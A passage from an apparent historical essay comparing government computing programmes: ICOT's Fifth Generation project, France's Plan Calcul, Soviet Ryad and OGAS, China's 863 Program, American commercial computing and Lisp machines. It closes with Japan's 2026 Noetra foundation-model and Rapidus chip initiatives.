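SICS opened in 1985 at the initiative of the telephone company Ericsson and the Swedish telecommunications agency. In its first year it started work on SICStus, a Prolog system that came to match ICOT's PSI-II without special hardware. The institute later moved into other fields and continued for many years after ICOT closed.

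### France chooses a champion

France had tried a much more direct policy in the 1960s. In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, and the United States withheld a powerful computer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which merged several smaller firms into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). The state subsidised CII and steered public orders towards it. The plan also created the research institute that became INRIA, where two of ICOT's foreign reviewers worked.

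The French state set CII's goal, but the company still needed customers. Keliher puts IBM's share of the West German market in the mid-1960s at almost three quarters and says its share in France was similar. Government offices might buy French computers out of loyalty or because they were told to, but private companies had little reason to do so.

In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European venture called Unidata. Franke and Röhr write that the partners never properly pooled their research and that national interests got in the way. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president in 1974, and the next year his government left Unidata and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was then under American control.

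The Plan Calcul lasted about nine years and ended soon after a change of president. The French government continued to intervene, and in 1979 it started a five-year programme for computing, telecommunications and electronics, which Keliher puts at £225 million.

### How the Soviet Union came to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger machine without rewriting all its software. Soviet factories made several ranges of computers that were not fully compatible, just as large enterprises were starting to use computers to manage production. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum explains that this made common standards increasingly necessary.

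The Soviet programme was Ryad, or the Unified System, a family of computers that followed IBM's design. Historians and officials give different dates for the decision to follow IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked it almost ten years earlier, although the official history put it in December 1969. Cappiello, in a University of Maryland thesis, dates the choice between developing technology and taking it from abroad to a Central Committee resolution of 1967. According to a CIA report, the final decision to follow IBM apparently came in 1969, though engineers must already have been developing some of the models.

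The Soviet government chose IBM's design for its Unified System of computers, though some leading Soviet designers would have preferred to work with Britain's ICL. It probably made the decision gradually. In 1966 the institute leading the project wrote a report that praised features of IBM's System/360, according to an essay published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* describes work in 1967 and 1968 on three models, which ran at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second. Factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow made them. By 1969 five allied countries had joined the project.

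Copying was very attractive because engineers could also copy the software that IBM and its customers had already written. But it meant that the Soviet machines would always be behind IBM's. IBM announced System/370 in 1970, before the first Ryad computers reached their users. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, describes the Ryad family as effectively a reverse-engineered System/360. It judges the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable importance to the Soviet economy.

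Soviet planners later copied System/370 as well, so the pressure from IBM lasted beyond one funding cycle. MITI's mainframe projects had the same two targets and produced competitive machines, but Japanese companies held licences to IBM's patents and knew that imports were coming. Soviet enterprises generally received their computers through the state plan and could not order an IBM machine instead.

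Users with more influence seem to have had more choice. According to Prokhorov's *System software history in the USSR and in the world* (2026), Soviet engineers continued to develop original designs for science and defence alongside the copies.

### A network nobody would share

From the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, promoted a national computer network that would collect data from the whole economy and help planners run it. Unlike the engineers who copied IBM, he had no existing system to work from. The network, later known as OGAS, would have a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and about 20,000 local ones. He estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over 15 years.

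The Politburo, the party's top committee, considered the plan in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and his ministry and the Central Statistical Administration both had reason to fear losing control over economic information. The leadership approved a much weaker version, in which ministries and factories set up their own computer systems. Many of these systems could not exchange data, although the original plan's main purpose had been to let them do so.

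Historians of OGAS largely blame this rivalry between ministries for the project's failure. The Soviet leadership could in theory have ordered the ministries to cooperate, but it relied on them to run the economy, so one-party rule did not produce a unified technology policy. MITI had a similar but milder rivalry with the Ministry of Education.

The Soviet reply to Japan, START, was far smaller. It was a temporary research group that ran from 1985 to 1988, with teams in Novosibirsk, Moscow and Tallinn. Vadim Kotov led it from Novosibirsk. Its members worked on parallel computers, programming tools and AI, and built a workstation called Kronos, whose processor they had designed to run the programming language Modula-2.

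START's researchers had unusual freedom because the project was partly outside the normal ministries. But this also meant that no factory was obliged to make what they designed. They produced working prototypes, but no large programme followed when the three years ended. ICOT had similar trouble getting its machines into use, even though it had manufacturers to build them.

### China's 863 Program

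In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, to warn that China would fall behind if it ignored the new technology programmes abroad. He approved their proposal within days. The resulting 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter, covered seven fields, including biotechnology, space and information technology.

The scientists were mainly thinking of the American Strategic Defense Initiative and Eureka, a European research programme that began in 1985 and that Ray describes as a response to the American plan. Japan mattered more to the 863 Program's theme on intelligent computers. Many Chinese researchers in the late 1980s were interested in machines like ICOT's, and the theme could easily have become a smaller Fifth Generation project.

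In 1990 the Chinese government set up a national centre for intelligent computing in Beijing under Li Guojie, a computer scientist who had trained and worked in the United States. Li has said that he and his colleagues decided to build a conventional parallel computer first rather than follow Japan. Their Dawning 1, completed in 1993, used standard processors and the Unix operating system. The team did much of the design in Silicon Valley, where parts were easier to get. A company that later grew out of the work sold the machine's successors.

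Li told this story after the Japanese project was widely seen as a failure, so he had every reason to present the decision as foresight. The machine is better evidence than his account, since it was plainly a commercial kind of computer built under a programme for intelligent computers. But the Chinese researchers also had an advantage over ICOT's planners of 1981, because by 1990 they could see how quickly ordinary processors were improving and how few people outside Japan were using ICOT's machines.

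### Regime type or distance from the market

| Programme | Who could change the plan | Who could end it | Could buyers refuse the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul | ministers and CII | the government | private buyers could |
| Alvey | project partners, with government consent | ministers in one department | yes |
| ESPRIT | the Commission, companies and governments | member governments together | yes |
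| ECRC | its three owners | its three owners | yes |
| Ryad | Soviet ministries, with their allies | the Soviet leadership | mostly not |
| OGAS | ministries whose data it needed | the Politburo | there was no product to buy, but ministries could resist |
| START | its researchers | its state sponsors | it put nothing on sale |
| 863 intelligent computers | the expert group and the centre | the Chinese leadership | yes, if they could import |

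Regime type is a poor guide to which programmes kept their funding. Democratic governments ended the Plan Calcul and Alvey but renewed ESPRIT. One-party governments blocked OGAS and let START lapse, but supported Ryad for decades and continued the 863 Program. Programmes in democracies did face the additional risk that a new president or minister would have no loyalty to them.

How close the work was to the market explains the commercial results better. Alvey and ESPRIT paid for research far from any product, and neither helped European industry as much as its planners wanted. ECRC worked on similar technology for three companies that could use it, and some of it reached their customers. The Chinese centre chose a machine that ordinary users already knew how to program.

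Distance from the market does not explain which programmes received more money. ESPRIT was about as far from the market as Alvey, but its budget grew while Alvey's shrank. Ryad lasted partly because dissatisfied users could not switch to another supplier. A programme's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is working, especially when the people who benefit from it also decide whether it continues.

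One-party rule and customers' lack of choice are hard to separate as explanations for the problems of Soviet computing, because the political system also decided whether customers had a choice. In China, the Communist Party remained in charge throughout, but by the early 1990s its economic reforms had given many buyers more freedom, and computer makers had to win at least some of their customers. This suggests that the lack of choice harmed Soviet computing more than one-party rule by itself did, although one example cannot settle the matter.

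Differences in market size and export controls also make the comparison uneven. Ray notes that Japan's home market was more than twice as large as Britain's, so a British company had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a new product. Even a well-designed Alvey programme might have left the British industry in decline. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers and chip-making equipment to communist countries, which gave Soviet engineers another reason to copy and made the copies harder to build. From the mid-1980s they relaxed these rules more for China than for the Soviet Union. Li's team could design its computer in California around American parts, which may account for much of the difference between Dawning and START.

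## Why commercially driven American computing pulled ahead

In 1982 IBM spent about as much on research every eight weeks as MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project in 11 years. According to a comparison usually credited to Odagiri and colleagues, IBM spent $1.5 billion, or 370 billion yen, on research that year, and Japan's electronics and communications equipment makers spent 2,150 billion yen in 1990. The project's largest annual budget, 7.2 billion yen in fiscal 1991, was about a third of 1 percent of what those makers spent in 1990.

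*General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) lists peak funding of 7.2 billion yen, with 90 people at ICOT and 500 at companies. That is about 12 million yen a person, a believable sum for an engineer and some equipment. Some published versions of the comparison give the peak as 7.2 million yen, which would have paid for about one engineer.

The project was tiny by the industry's standards, but the industry's budgets also covered other products. IBM was paying for work on mainframes, disk drives and printers, and Japan's electronics makers were developing televisions and telephone exchanges. A fairer comparison is with what others spent on the same problem. Gordon Bell had led minicomputer design at the American company DEC and later ran computing at the National Science Foundation. He wrote in *Ultracomputers* (1992) that several hundred million dollars had gone into "a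 couple of massively parallel computers" in the United States over the previous decade, much of it from DARPA. The Fifth Generation project cost between $217 million and $417 million, depending on the exchange rate. The two governments spent similar amounts on similar machines, and neither got one that many customers wanted, so the American advantage must have come from something other than this spending.

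### How sales pay for the next processor

Stickel had blamed low sales for the high price of ICOT's special processors. If a processor costs $50 million to design, a maker that sells 500 machines, about the number of PSI-IIs ever built, has to recover $100,000 from each. A maker that sells 5 million has to recover only $10 from each, so it can charge a little more and spend the difference on a better design. Programmers also prefer to write for machines that many people own, and the extra software attracts more buyers.

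By 1992, according to Bell's figures, traditional supercomputers gave a buyer between 500 and 1,000 arithmetic operations per second for each dollar, at their theoretical best, while the microprocessors in workstations gave about 5,000. New supercomputers took four or five years to develop and machines built from microprocessors took three, so the cheaper technology also had more chances to improve.

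Customers had another reason to prefer fast ordinary processors, which speed up a whole program without anyone having to rewrite it. Adding processors speeds up only the part of the program that can be shared among them. If a program takes 1,000 hours on one processor and all but one of those hours can be shared evenly among 1,000 processors, the shared part takes about an hour and the rest still takes an hour. The job therefore takes two hours, and half of the machine's capacity is wasted. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Bell used it to show that 99.9 percent of a program must run in parallel for 1,000 processors to be even 50 percent efficient.

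Nobody in the United States had to decide in advance which design would win. Bell counted about 20 efforts to build computers from many microprocessors, by large companies such as IBM and by small ones in America and Europe. Fujitsu and NEC were among them, also competing for customers. One company on his list, Alliant, had already gone out of business. Most of the others gave up or were sold within a few years, and their customers switched to other products.

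MITI also reviewed its spending every year. It had to negotiate each budget with the Ministry of Finance, according to Furukawa's history, reprinted by Kahaner. But the ministries were negotiating funding for a single plan, and neither had another machine to turn to if it fell short.

Furukawa's forecasts in that history show how badly even a well-informed insider could misjudge commercial machines. Early in 1993 he expected that by 2000 a large cabinet would hold 500 to 1,000 inference processors and could reach 1 billion LIPS, or 1 million to 2 million LIPS per processor. In November 1993 ICOT released the first version of KLIC, its KL1 system for ordinary workstations. Uchida reports that it ran at 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one of DEC's. These speeds are for a single processor, without the overhead of parallel work, but they show that machines already on sale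 had reached the per-processor speed Furukawa expected for 2000.

### Workstations and personal computers

Apollo Computer sold the first successful engineering workstations in the early 1980s, with its own operating system and type of network. Sun Microsystems, which started in 1982, used a standard Motorola processor and a version of Unix from Berkeley. Its machines were easier to connect to other companies' equipment, and customers moved to Sun. Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989.

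Meanwhile, in 1987, Sun began replacing the Motorola chip with its own design, SPARC. Its customers could keep most of their Unix programs by recompiling them. Sun had much more reason than ICOT to switch quickly, because its customers could buy from other companies.

Personal computers sold in far larger numbers. IBM designed its 1981 PC in about a year from parts anyone could buy, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Compaq and many others were soon selling compatible machines. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new line whose internal connections rivals could copy only under licence, but most buyers stayed with the compatible machines. IBM lost about $5 billion in 1992 and $8 billion in 1993.

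IBM's research budget was many times larger than ICOT's, but it evidently did not protect the company, which did badly while the American computing industry did well. The industry therefore did not succeed just because its largest company spent more.

Some people saw at the time how much sales volume would matter. Gaines argued in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) that the need for a consumer market for powerful chips drove the Japanese plan. If he was right, the planners understood the economics well but chose the wrong product. Personal computers and video games gave chipmakers their mass market, and neither required a machine that reasoned with logic. Japan's Nintendo did as much as any American company to create the market for games, without a national project.

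### Lisp machines

American companies also built special computers for AI, and they failed too. Lisp was the main language of American AI research, and ordinary computers of the 1970s ran it slowly. With DARPA's support, MIT's AI laboratory designed a single-user computer for Lisp. Like ICOT's PSI, this machine tagged each word of memory with its data type. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of the laboratory around 1980. Xerox and Texas Instruments later sold Lisp machines of their own.

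Lisp machines often cost more than $50,000 each, but programmers liked them. AI laboratories bought them, many with DARPA's money, and so did companies that wanted to try expert systems. Then other companies wrote fast Lisp compilers for Sun workstations and similar computers. Expert systems also moved to more common languages. CLIPS, a tool NASA developed in the mid-1980s, was written in C and ran on almost any computer. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

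Private investors had made much the same technical bet as MITI and lost it for much the same reason, so it is hard to argue that markets are better than ministries at choosing a technology. But the private mistake ended sooner. A company such as Lucid, which started in 1984, could make money by writing a Lisp that made the special machines unnecessary, and it had no reason to wait for their makers to agree. No outside company did this for KL1, and its users got a full version for ordinary computers only when ICOT's own plan reached that point in 1993.

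This comparison slightly overstates the market's merits. Lisp had a large community of programmers before anyone built a machine for it, whereas ICOT had to create both KL1 and its community of programmers. Buyers can also abandon good products too quickly. Many programmers who had used Lisp machines thought that what replaced them was worse.

### The market in 1980, 1990 and 2000

American computing pulled ahead unevenly, and Japan led in chips at the end of the 1980s. The figures below are approximate because market researchers counted differently.

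| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers sold worldwide | under 1 million | over 20 million | about 135 million |
| American companies' share of chip sales | about 60% | just under 40% | about half |
| Japanese companies' share of chip sales | about a quarter | about half | a little over a quarter |
| Japanese companies' share of the main type of memory chip (DRAM) | under half | about 70% | about a quarter |

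Intel had sold the first successful DRAM memory chip, but Japanese competition drove it out of that business in 1985, and it concentrated on processors, which turned out to be the better business. Memory chips from different companies were interchangeable, so makers had to compete on price and defect rates, and Japanese factories were very good at both. A program written for Intel's processors would not run on most others, so every new PC program gave customers another reason to stay with Intel. In 1992 Intel overtook NEC as the world's largest chipmaker, and a year later American companies regained their overall lead. By then Samsung and other Korean firms were taking the memory market from Japan, largely by investing in factories as heavily as the Japanese had.

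The United States never lost its lead in software. Around 1990 its companies had roughly three quarters of the world market for ready-made programs. Japanese software companies mostly wrote custom programs for individual clients, so they could not spread development costs over millions of copies.

MITI's policy had helped Japanese computer makers become good at matching one IBM mainframe after another. That success may have made it harder for them to adapt when customers began to replace mainframes with networks of small computers. The gap with the United States opened again as customers made this change.

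The Fifth Generation project was too small to have moved any of these market shares. The shares show the conditions in which its results had to be put to use, which by the early 1990s favoured cheap standard hardware that ran a lot of software.

### What Brooks and Bell advised

In his 1984 dissent from the Pentagon panel's report, Brooks wanted the government to back powerful microcomputers because the market was already driving their development. The rest of the panel supported DARPA but partly agreed with him on this. The summary of the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) records disagreement about how soon AI would be useful, but all the members agreed that the armed forces were only beginning to use the microcomputers, personal computers and networks already on sale. They recommended that military units experiment with off-the-shelf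 microprocessors, as the crew of the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson was doing.

The panel also warned that faster hardware might not be enough. A laboratory expert system might have 100 rules and take a day to answer, while one used for life-or-death decisions would need about 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second. The panel thought that collecting those rules from human experts could cost more than the hardware and everything else combined.

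But the panel also accepted a forecast that made Brooks's advice look short-sighted. According to the report, it was widely agreed that physical limits would soon stop conventional computers from getting faster and cheaper, so further progress would require radically parallel designs. ICOT's planners were betting on the same forecast. It was correct but about 20 years early, which made it of little use to a ten-year project. Ordinary processors kept getting faster until the mid-2000s, when overheating limited their clock speeds and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip.

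By 1992 the American government was paying for parallel computers again, this time for science. The goal was a teraflop, or a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Intel was offering a $300 million machine that would in theory exceed this speed. Bell expected an equally powerful machine to cost between $30 million and $40 million in three years, so he advised the government to wait and spend the savings on training and software.

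Bell also thought that officials should not choose computer designs. When the government pays for a design and then buys the product, nobody has to test it against the alternatives, and companies with other designs lose the adventurous customers they need at the start. He knew of no successful product that had come from government funding of a company's product development. BBN, which built the switching computers for the ARPANET, did well for almost a decade while the government paid for the work and bought the results, but by 1992 it was a minor supplier in a flourishing market. Bell wanted government laboratories to keep buying computers, but as demanding customers that chose their own machines and first tried them on their own programs.

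Events mostly supported Bell's forecast but gave less support to his advice. The first teraflop computer ran in December 1996, about a year later than he had predicted. Intel built it from thousands of ordinary Pentium Pro processors for roughly $50 million. But the Department of Energy had paid Intel to develop it for simulating nuclear weapons. This does not quite contradict Bell, who had allowed an exception for clear military needs, but it shows that the government was still paying for the fastest machines.

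Bell was less successful at picking a winner himself. He thought a machine from Kendall Square Research, a young American company, was the most likely model for future parallel computers, but the company stopped making computers in 1994. If someone with his experience could be so wrong about a machine he had examined closely, a government has good reason not to depend on one design.

### Public money in American computing

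Washington paid for a far larger share of private companies' research than Tokyo did, so this was not a contest between Japan's government and America's free market. The American tax credit for research was also larger than Japan's equivalent, both in total and as a share of research spending. Saxonhouse's paper for the Cato Institute puts the American credit at $2.3 billion, on research spending of $153 billion.

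According to the US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), federal spending on computer science research rose from $180 million in 1976 to $960 million in 1995, after adjusting for inflation. The government supplied about 70 percent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering. It was also one of the computer industry's most important early customers. IBM learned much of what it knew about building large computers from an air-defence contract in the 1950s.

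In two of the Council's examples, public money helped develop ideas that came from IBM but that the company was slow to sell. IBM engineers worked out in the 1970s that a processor with a small set of simple instructions could run faster than one with many complicated instructions. DARPA then paid for teams at Berkeley and Stanford to develop this idea, known as RISC, and their work led to Sun's SPARC processors and to the company MIPS. An IBM researcher also proposed relational databases, which store information in linked tables, but IBM already sold another kind of database and was in no hurry to compete with it. A Berkeley group funded by the National Science Foundation built a working system, which led to several new companies.

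SPARC and MIPS processors were also in the workstations that overtook ICOT's special hardware in Van Roy's comparison. So the commercial machines that made the Fifth Generation's processors obsolete came partly from government research.

The U.S. government decided less than Japan's did. DARPA supported two university teams with competing designs, but it did not promise to buy either one, and it set no date for a finished computer. Companies decided whether to make the chips, and customers decided whether to buy them. A researcher whom DARPA turned down could also apply to the National Science Foundation, NASA or one of the armed services, which favored different kinds of work. ICOT's researchers had one sponsor, whose single plan included the machine to be built.

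The Council's account is biased towards success. Its committee included many computer scientists, whose field depended on federal money, and chose most of its case studies from technologies that had become important. DARPA also backed many projects that failed, including much of Strategic Computing.

The ARPANET does not fit this contrast either. DARPA set the goal, selected the contractor and paid for everything, and the network became the basis of the Internet. It fits Bell's rule only if BBN's later decline matters more than the network BBN helped to build. But DARPA had not decided in advance what people would do with the network, which left much more room for surprises than a plan that specified the language, the hardware and the applications. Email became the network's most popular use although nobody had planned it.

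### Spreading computers through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a different explanation in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that some technologies, such as electricity and computers, are useful in almost every industry, and that a country gains most from them by using them throughout its economy. Most accounts of technological competition concentrate instead on which country invents a new technology or dominates the industry that makes it. In Ding's account, widespread adoption takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on large numbers of people with ordinary engineering skills.

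By the late 1980s Japan led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it did not overtake the United States. Ding thinks leading new industries was not enough because Japan trained too few people to use computers in the rest of the economy. American universities had made computer science a separate subject early, with public money, and worked closely with companies. Their graduates went to banks, airlines and shops as well as computer makers.

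Figures from 1993 fit this argument. A Japanese employee was about a fifth as likely as an American one to have a personal computer at work, and a sixth as likely to have it connected to an office network. Japanese managers were an eighth as likely as American managers to use one. Japan had 3.13 million electronic mailboxes, while the United States had 40 million, about six times as many per person.

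ICOT did spread some skills. Uchida counted about 30 researchers from the project who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and more than 2,100 people had downloaded its free software by late 1994. But these people were mostly specialists in parallel computing and logic, while Ding's argument concerns the far larger number of people who could have installed a stock-control system. MITI had at least noticed the problem, as its unsuccessful Sigma project shows.

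### Other explanations for Japan's slow start with computers

*Maximizing U.S. Interests in Science and Technology Relations with Japan* (National Research Council, 1997) describes Japan as unusually good at putting new technology to use. Japanese steelmakers adopted an Austrian furnace of the early 1950s much faster than American steelmakers did. The government negotiated the licences, and companies cooperated on the related technology and then competed hard to use it. The government also made Texas Instruments, like IBM, license its basic technology in return for access to the market. Ding can reply that every technology needs its own skills, but he then has to explain why Japan was slow to build up the skills computing needed. Part of the answer may be that officials could bargain for a furnace or a set of patents much more easily than for thousands of small programs written in English.

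The Japanese language was another obstacle. Typing it requires software that turns phonetic spelling into thousands of characters, which early personal computers struggled to display. Many offices bought machines that only did word processing. NEC's personal computers, which had special hardware for Japanese characters, took more than half the Japanese market in the 1980s, but they did not run most IBM-compatible software. In 1990 new software let ordinary IBM-compatible computers handle Japanese, and in 1992 Compaq started a price war. Personal computer sales grew very quickly in the mid-1990s. The supply of trained people cannot have changed much in so short a time, so at least part of the gap came from prices and incompatible machines.

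Economic conditions explain less of the gap in 1993 than they might seem to. The rise of the yen after 1985 hurt exporters, and the collapse of share and land prices from 1990 made companies cut spending. But Japanese companies had bought few personal computers even in the late 1980s, when credit was cheap and they were investing enormous sums. The slump better explains what happened later in the decade.

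The timing also limits what Ding's theory can explain. American productivity growth did not speed up until about 1995, after years in which economists wondered why computers seemed to make so little difference. By then, ordinary workstations had been faster than ICOT's machines for several years. The spread of computers may explain the American economy's strength in the late 1990s, but ICOT's hardware lost its lead because commercial processors sold in large numbers and improved quickly. The two processes helped each other, since offices that learned to use computers added to the sales that paid for new chips.

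Britain is a useful check on both explanations. In the early 1980s its government paid half the cost of putting computers in schools, the BBC taught programming on television, and British families bought home computers at one of the highest rates in the world. Most of the country's computer makers declined anyway, because their home market was small and their machines were incompatible with the IBM PC. Acorn, which made the BBC's computer, lost its independence in 1985. That year its engineers finished ARM, a small processor based on the RISC ideas from Berkeley. ARM was not part of any government plan of the time, and its descendants now run nearly every mobile phone in the world.

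## Government AI programmes of the 2020s compared with the earlier record

On 30 June 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), known as MITI until 2001, chose a new company, Noetra, to build a national AI model. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists among Noetra's investors seven of the eight manufacturers that took part in the Fifth Generation project. Noetra's research partner, the state institute AIST, absorbed the Electrotechnical Laboratory in 2001. Noetra also borrows engineers from its member companies, as ICOT did.

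### Japan's national model

Noetra is developing a foundation model, a large neural network that companies can adapt to many tasks. A neural network learns patterns from examples by adjusting numerical settings called weights, so nobody has to write its knowledge down as rules. METI wants a model for physical AI, the use of AI to help run robots, vehicles and factories. The ministry aims to help Japan catch up with the United States and China, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

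Japan's government is providing 387.3 billion yen for its AI initiative in fiscal 2026. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, puts total government support at up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with later funding dependent on progress. The first year's funding is about seven times what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project over 11 years. Japanese prices have risen by only about 30 percent since the mid-1980s, so the first year's funding is still more than five times as large after adjusting for inflation.

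The estimated five-year cost has risen to 1.8 trillion yen, mainly because memory chips have become more expensive and the yen has fallen, according to *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增，日媒：将直接加重国库负担* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on Nikkei Asia. This is a forecast and does not mean the government has agreed to pay that amount. But the state is covering all the spending on processors and research, while Noetra's 44 investors had put in only about 1 billion yen between them, roughly 0.25 percent of the government's first-year contribution.

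The companies in the Fifth Generation project also contributed little besides staff. One of Noetra's founders is SoftBank Corp., a telephone company. Its parent, SoftBank Group, invested about $30 billion of its own money in the American company OpenAI in 2025, while Noetra's 44 investors have together put in only about $6 million. They may be waiting to see a working model before they risk more.

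### Who decides, and when the money can stop

NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial research, manages the project. Its basic plan of March 2026, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, sets much looser targets than the inference speeds and vocabulary sizes of 1981. The model should understand and reason about text, images, video and sound by March 2029, and also handle information about physical space by March 2031. The plan sets no required test scores because there are no established measures yet for models that handle several kinds of data.

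A METI board can revise the targets. Every year, outside experts will review the model's performance and what developers elsewhere have achieved, then decide whether the work should continue. MITI also reviewed the Fifth Generation project, but the project's plan already included a large machine built to run one language. NEDO has left the design of the model to Noetra.

*「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), NEDO's call for proposals to develop multimodal foundation models for AI robots and physical AI, lets the first contract run only until March 2028. NEDO can cut the budget or stop the work after a review. It will also own the intellectual property in the main model, so that one company cannot withhold the results from the rest of Japanese industry.

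The call was less flexible about competition. Applicants had to bid for the whole project, so the state is backing one main team, whereas the Real World Computing programme funded several approaches at once and DARPA bought early versions of competing parallel computers. Japan's new project still has a smaller research track for other ideas. According to GENIAC (2026), a METI programme that has helped companies pay for computing power since 2024, AIST runs this track while Noetra develops the model.

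Noetra plans to start building its own computing centre in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028, three months after its first contract ends. Officials will therefore have to decide on the next contract before the centre has trained anything. They can judge the earlier models that Noetra trains on rented computers, but the nearly finished building and its expensive equipment will make it harder to stop the project. ICOT's reviewers similarly complained that results arrived after the main decisions.

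### Ordinary hardware and a moving target

The centre will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to AI companies around the world. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* estimates that the racks alone will cost between $1.9 billion and $2.7 billion. At the end of the Fifth Generation project, Tech Monitor reported that most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes. Noetra avoids that problem by buying chips that thousands of programmers already know how to use.

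Tom's Hardware expected Rubin racks to reach volume production in the second half of 2026, so the design will be almost two years old when the centre opens. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation about once a year. But old GPUs still run current software, and Noetra could rent them out or use them for other work, which ICOT could not do with its parallel inference machines.

Kazuo Hiyane of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, whom Sun quotes, thinks fewer than 30,000 GPUs are far too few for a physical AI model with a trillion weights. Noetra will also need GPUs to process video, label data, run simulations and help Japanese companies adapt the model. If GPU prices rise and the budget does not, it will have to buy fewer.

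Hiyane is probably right about the competing demands, but the number of chips does not by itself rule out a large model. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion weights on 2,048 older Nvidia chips. Noetra is more likely to be limited by the number of experiments it can run, since developers usually try many designs before committing to a large training run.

Noetra is doing catch-up work, at least at first. At a briefing in February 2026, METI and NEDO said Japan would first develop a model about as good as the open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that Japanese companies already use, and then extend it step by step. MITI's two clear successes in computing were also catch-up projects, which seems encouraging. But IBM replaced its mainframes only every few years, while AI companies release better models every few months. In that respect Noetra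 more closely resembles Sigma, whose engineers wrote specifications for programming tools while the tools on the market kept changing. Revising the targets every year should help, though it also means that the state's goals follow the products of private companies abroad.

Noetra's membership may be an advantage. Its investors include banks, steelmakers, builders and makers of robots and machine tools, most of which do not compete with each other and could use the model themselves. In the patent studies, consortia did better when their members were not rivals, but also when their members worked on similar technology, which banks and steelmakers do not. A few companies that sell their own AI, including SoftBank and NEC, will do most of the technical work.

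### Rapidus and the return to chips

Japan is spending even more on Rapidus, a company that eight large Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips. Rapidus uses technology from IBM, which also licensed its patents to Japan's first computer makers. UNN's *Japan invests $16 billion in its own startup Rapidus*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that a further 631.5 billion yen has brought the government's support to 2.6 trillion yen, or about $16 billion. Fudzilla put private investment at 100 billion yen and reported that in November 2025 the trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus a national project "that we must make a success out of".

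Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in the second half of fiscal 2027. Taiwan's TSMC began mass-producing chips of this class in late 2025, so Rapidus will start about two years behind even if it stays on schedule. Like Japan's mainframe makers, it knows what it has to match. But it also needs customers who will trust a new factory with expensive designs, and the world chip market has no equivalent of JECC, the rental company that helped Japanese makers sell computers at home.

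The government is also helping to create demand. Fujitsu was one of Rapidus's first customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu plans dedicated 1.4nm AI chip manufactured entirely in Japan by Rapidus* says that NEDO is expected to pay about two thirds of the chip's initial development cost of 58 billion yen. Bell's 1992 warning applies here, because an order for a chip whose design the state subsidises is weak evidence that the factory can compete. Rapidus may need such customers to get started, but orders from companies that pay the full price would be much better evidence.

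NEDO has kept some control over the money. Semiconductor Digest reported that NEDO had to approve the plans and budget for two of Rapidus's research projects in fiscal 2025. Both belong to a larger chips and communications programme, for which NEDO lists a total budget of 3.5887 trillion yen between fiscal 2020 and 2029. NEDO wants at least 80 percent of the programme's research themes to meet their technical targets and at least half to have results in practical use about three years after they finish. A target for practical use would have settled much of the argument about whether the Fifth Generation was supposed to lead to products. However, managers can meet such targets by choosing easy themes, and several small successes would not make up for the loss if Rapidus failed.

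### What Japan now wants, and what it remembers

In 1981 JIPDEC wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries. The government's language in 2026 is more modest. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), another Jiji report, says revised national security documents will set the goal of becoming a leading AI nation behind the United States and China. The documents will also call for less dependence on foreign AI, more investment in physical AI and automated driving, and technology that other countries cannot do without.

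Ministers have used the fear of falling behind to argue for other policies too. In June the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" as he defended a bill to let developers train models on data such as medical and criminal records without people's consent, according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026). Opposition parties were worried about leaks. As when DARPA invoked Japan in 1983, the fear can be sincere and also help get a bill passed.

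The Fifth Generation still comes up in Japanese discussion of these plans. Hideto Tomabechi, a computer scientist who often visited ICOT from Carnegie Mellon University, discusses it in InterFM's *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026), a radio programme summary. He thinks the project went wrong when a question about software became a project to build hardware, and that engineers should begin with the mathematics, then develop algorithms, and only then design the machines to run them. Japanese budgets favour things people can see, so the order tends to be reversed.

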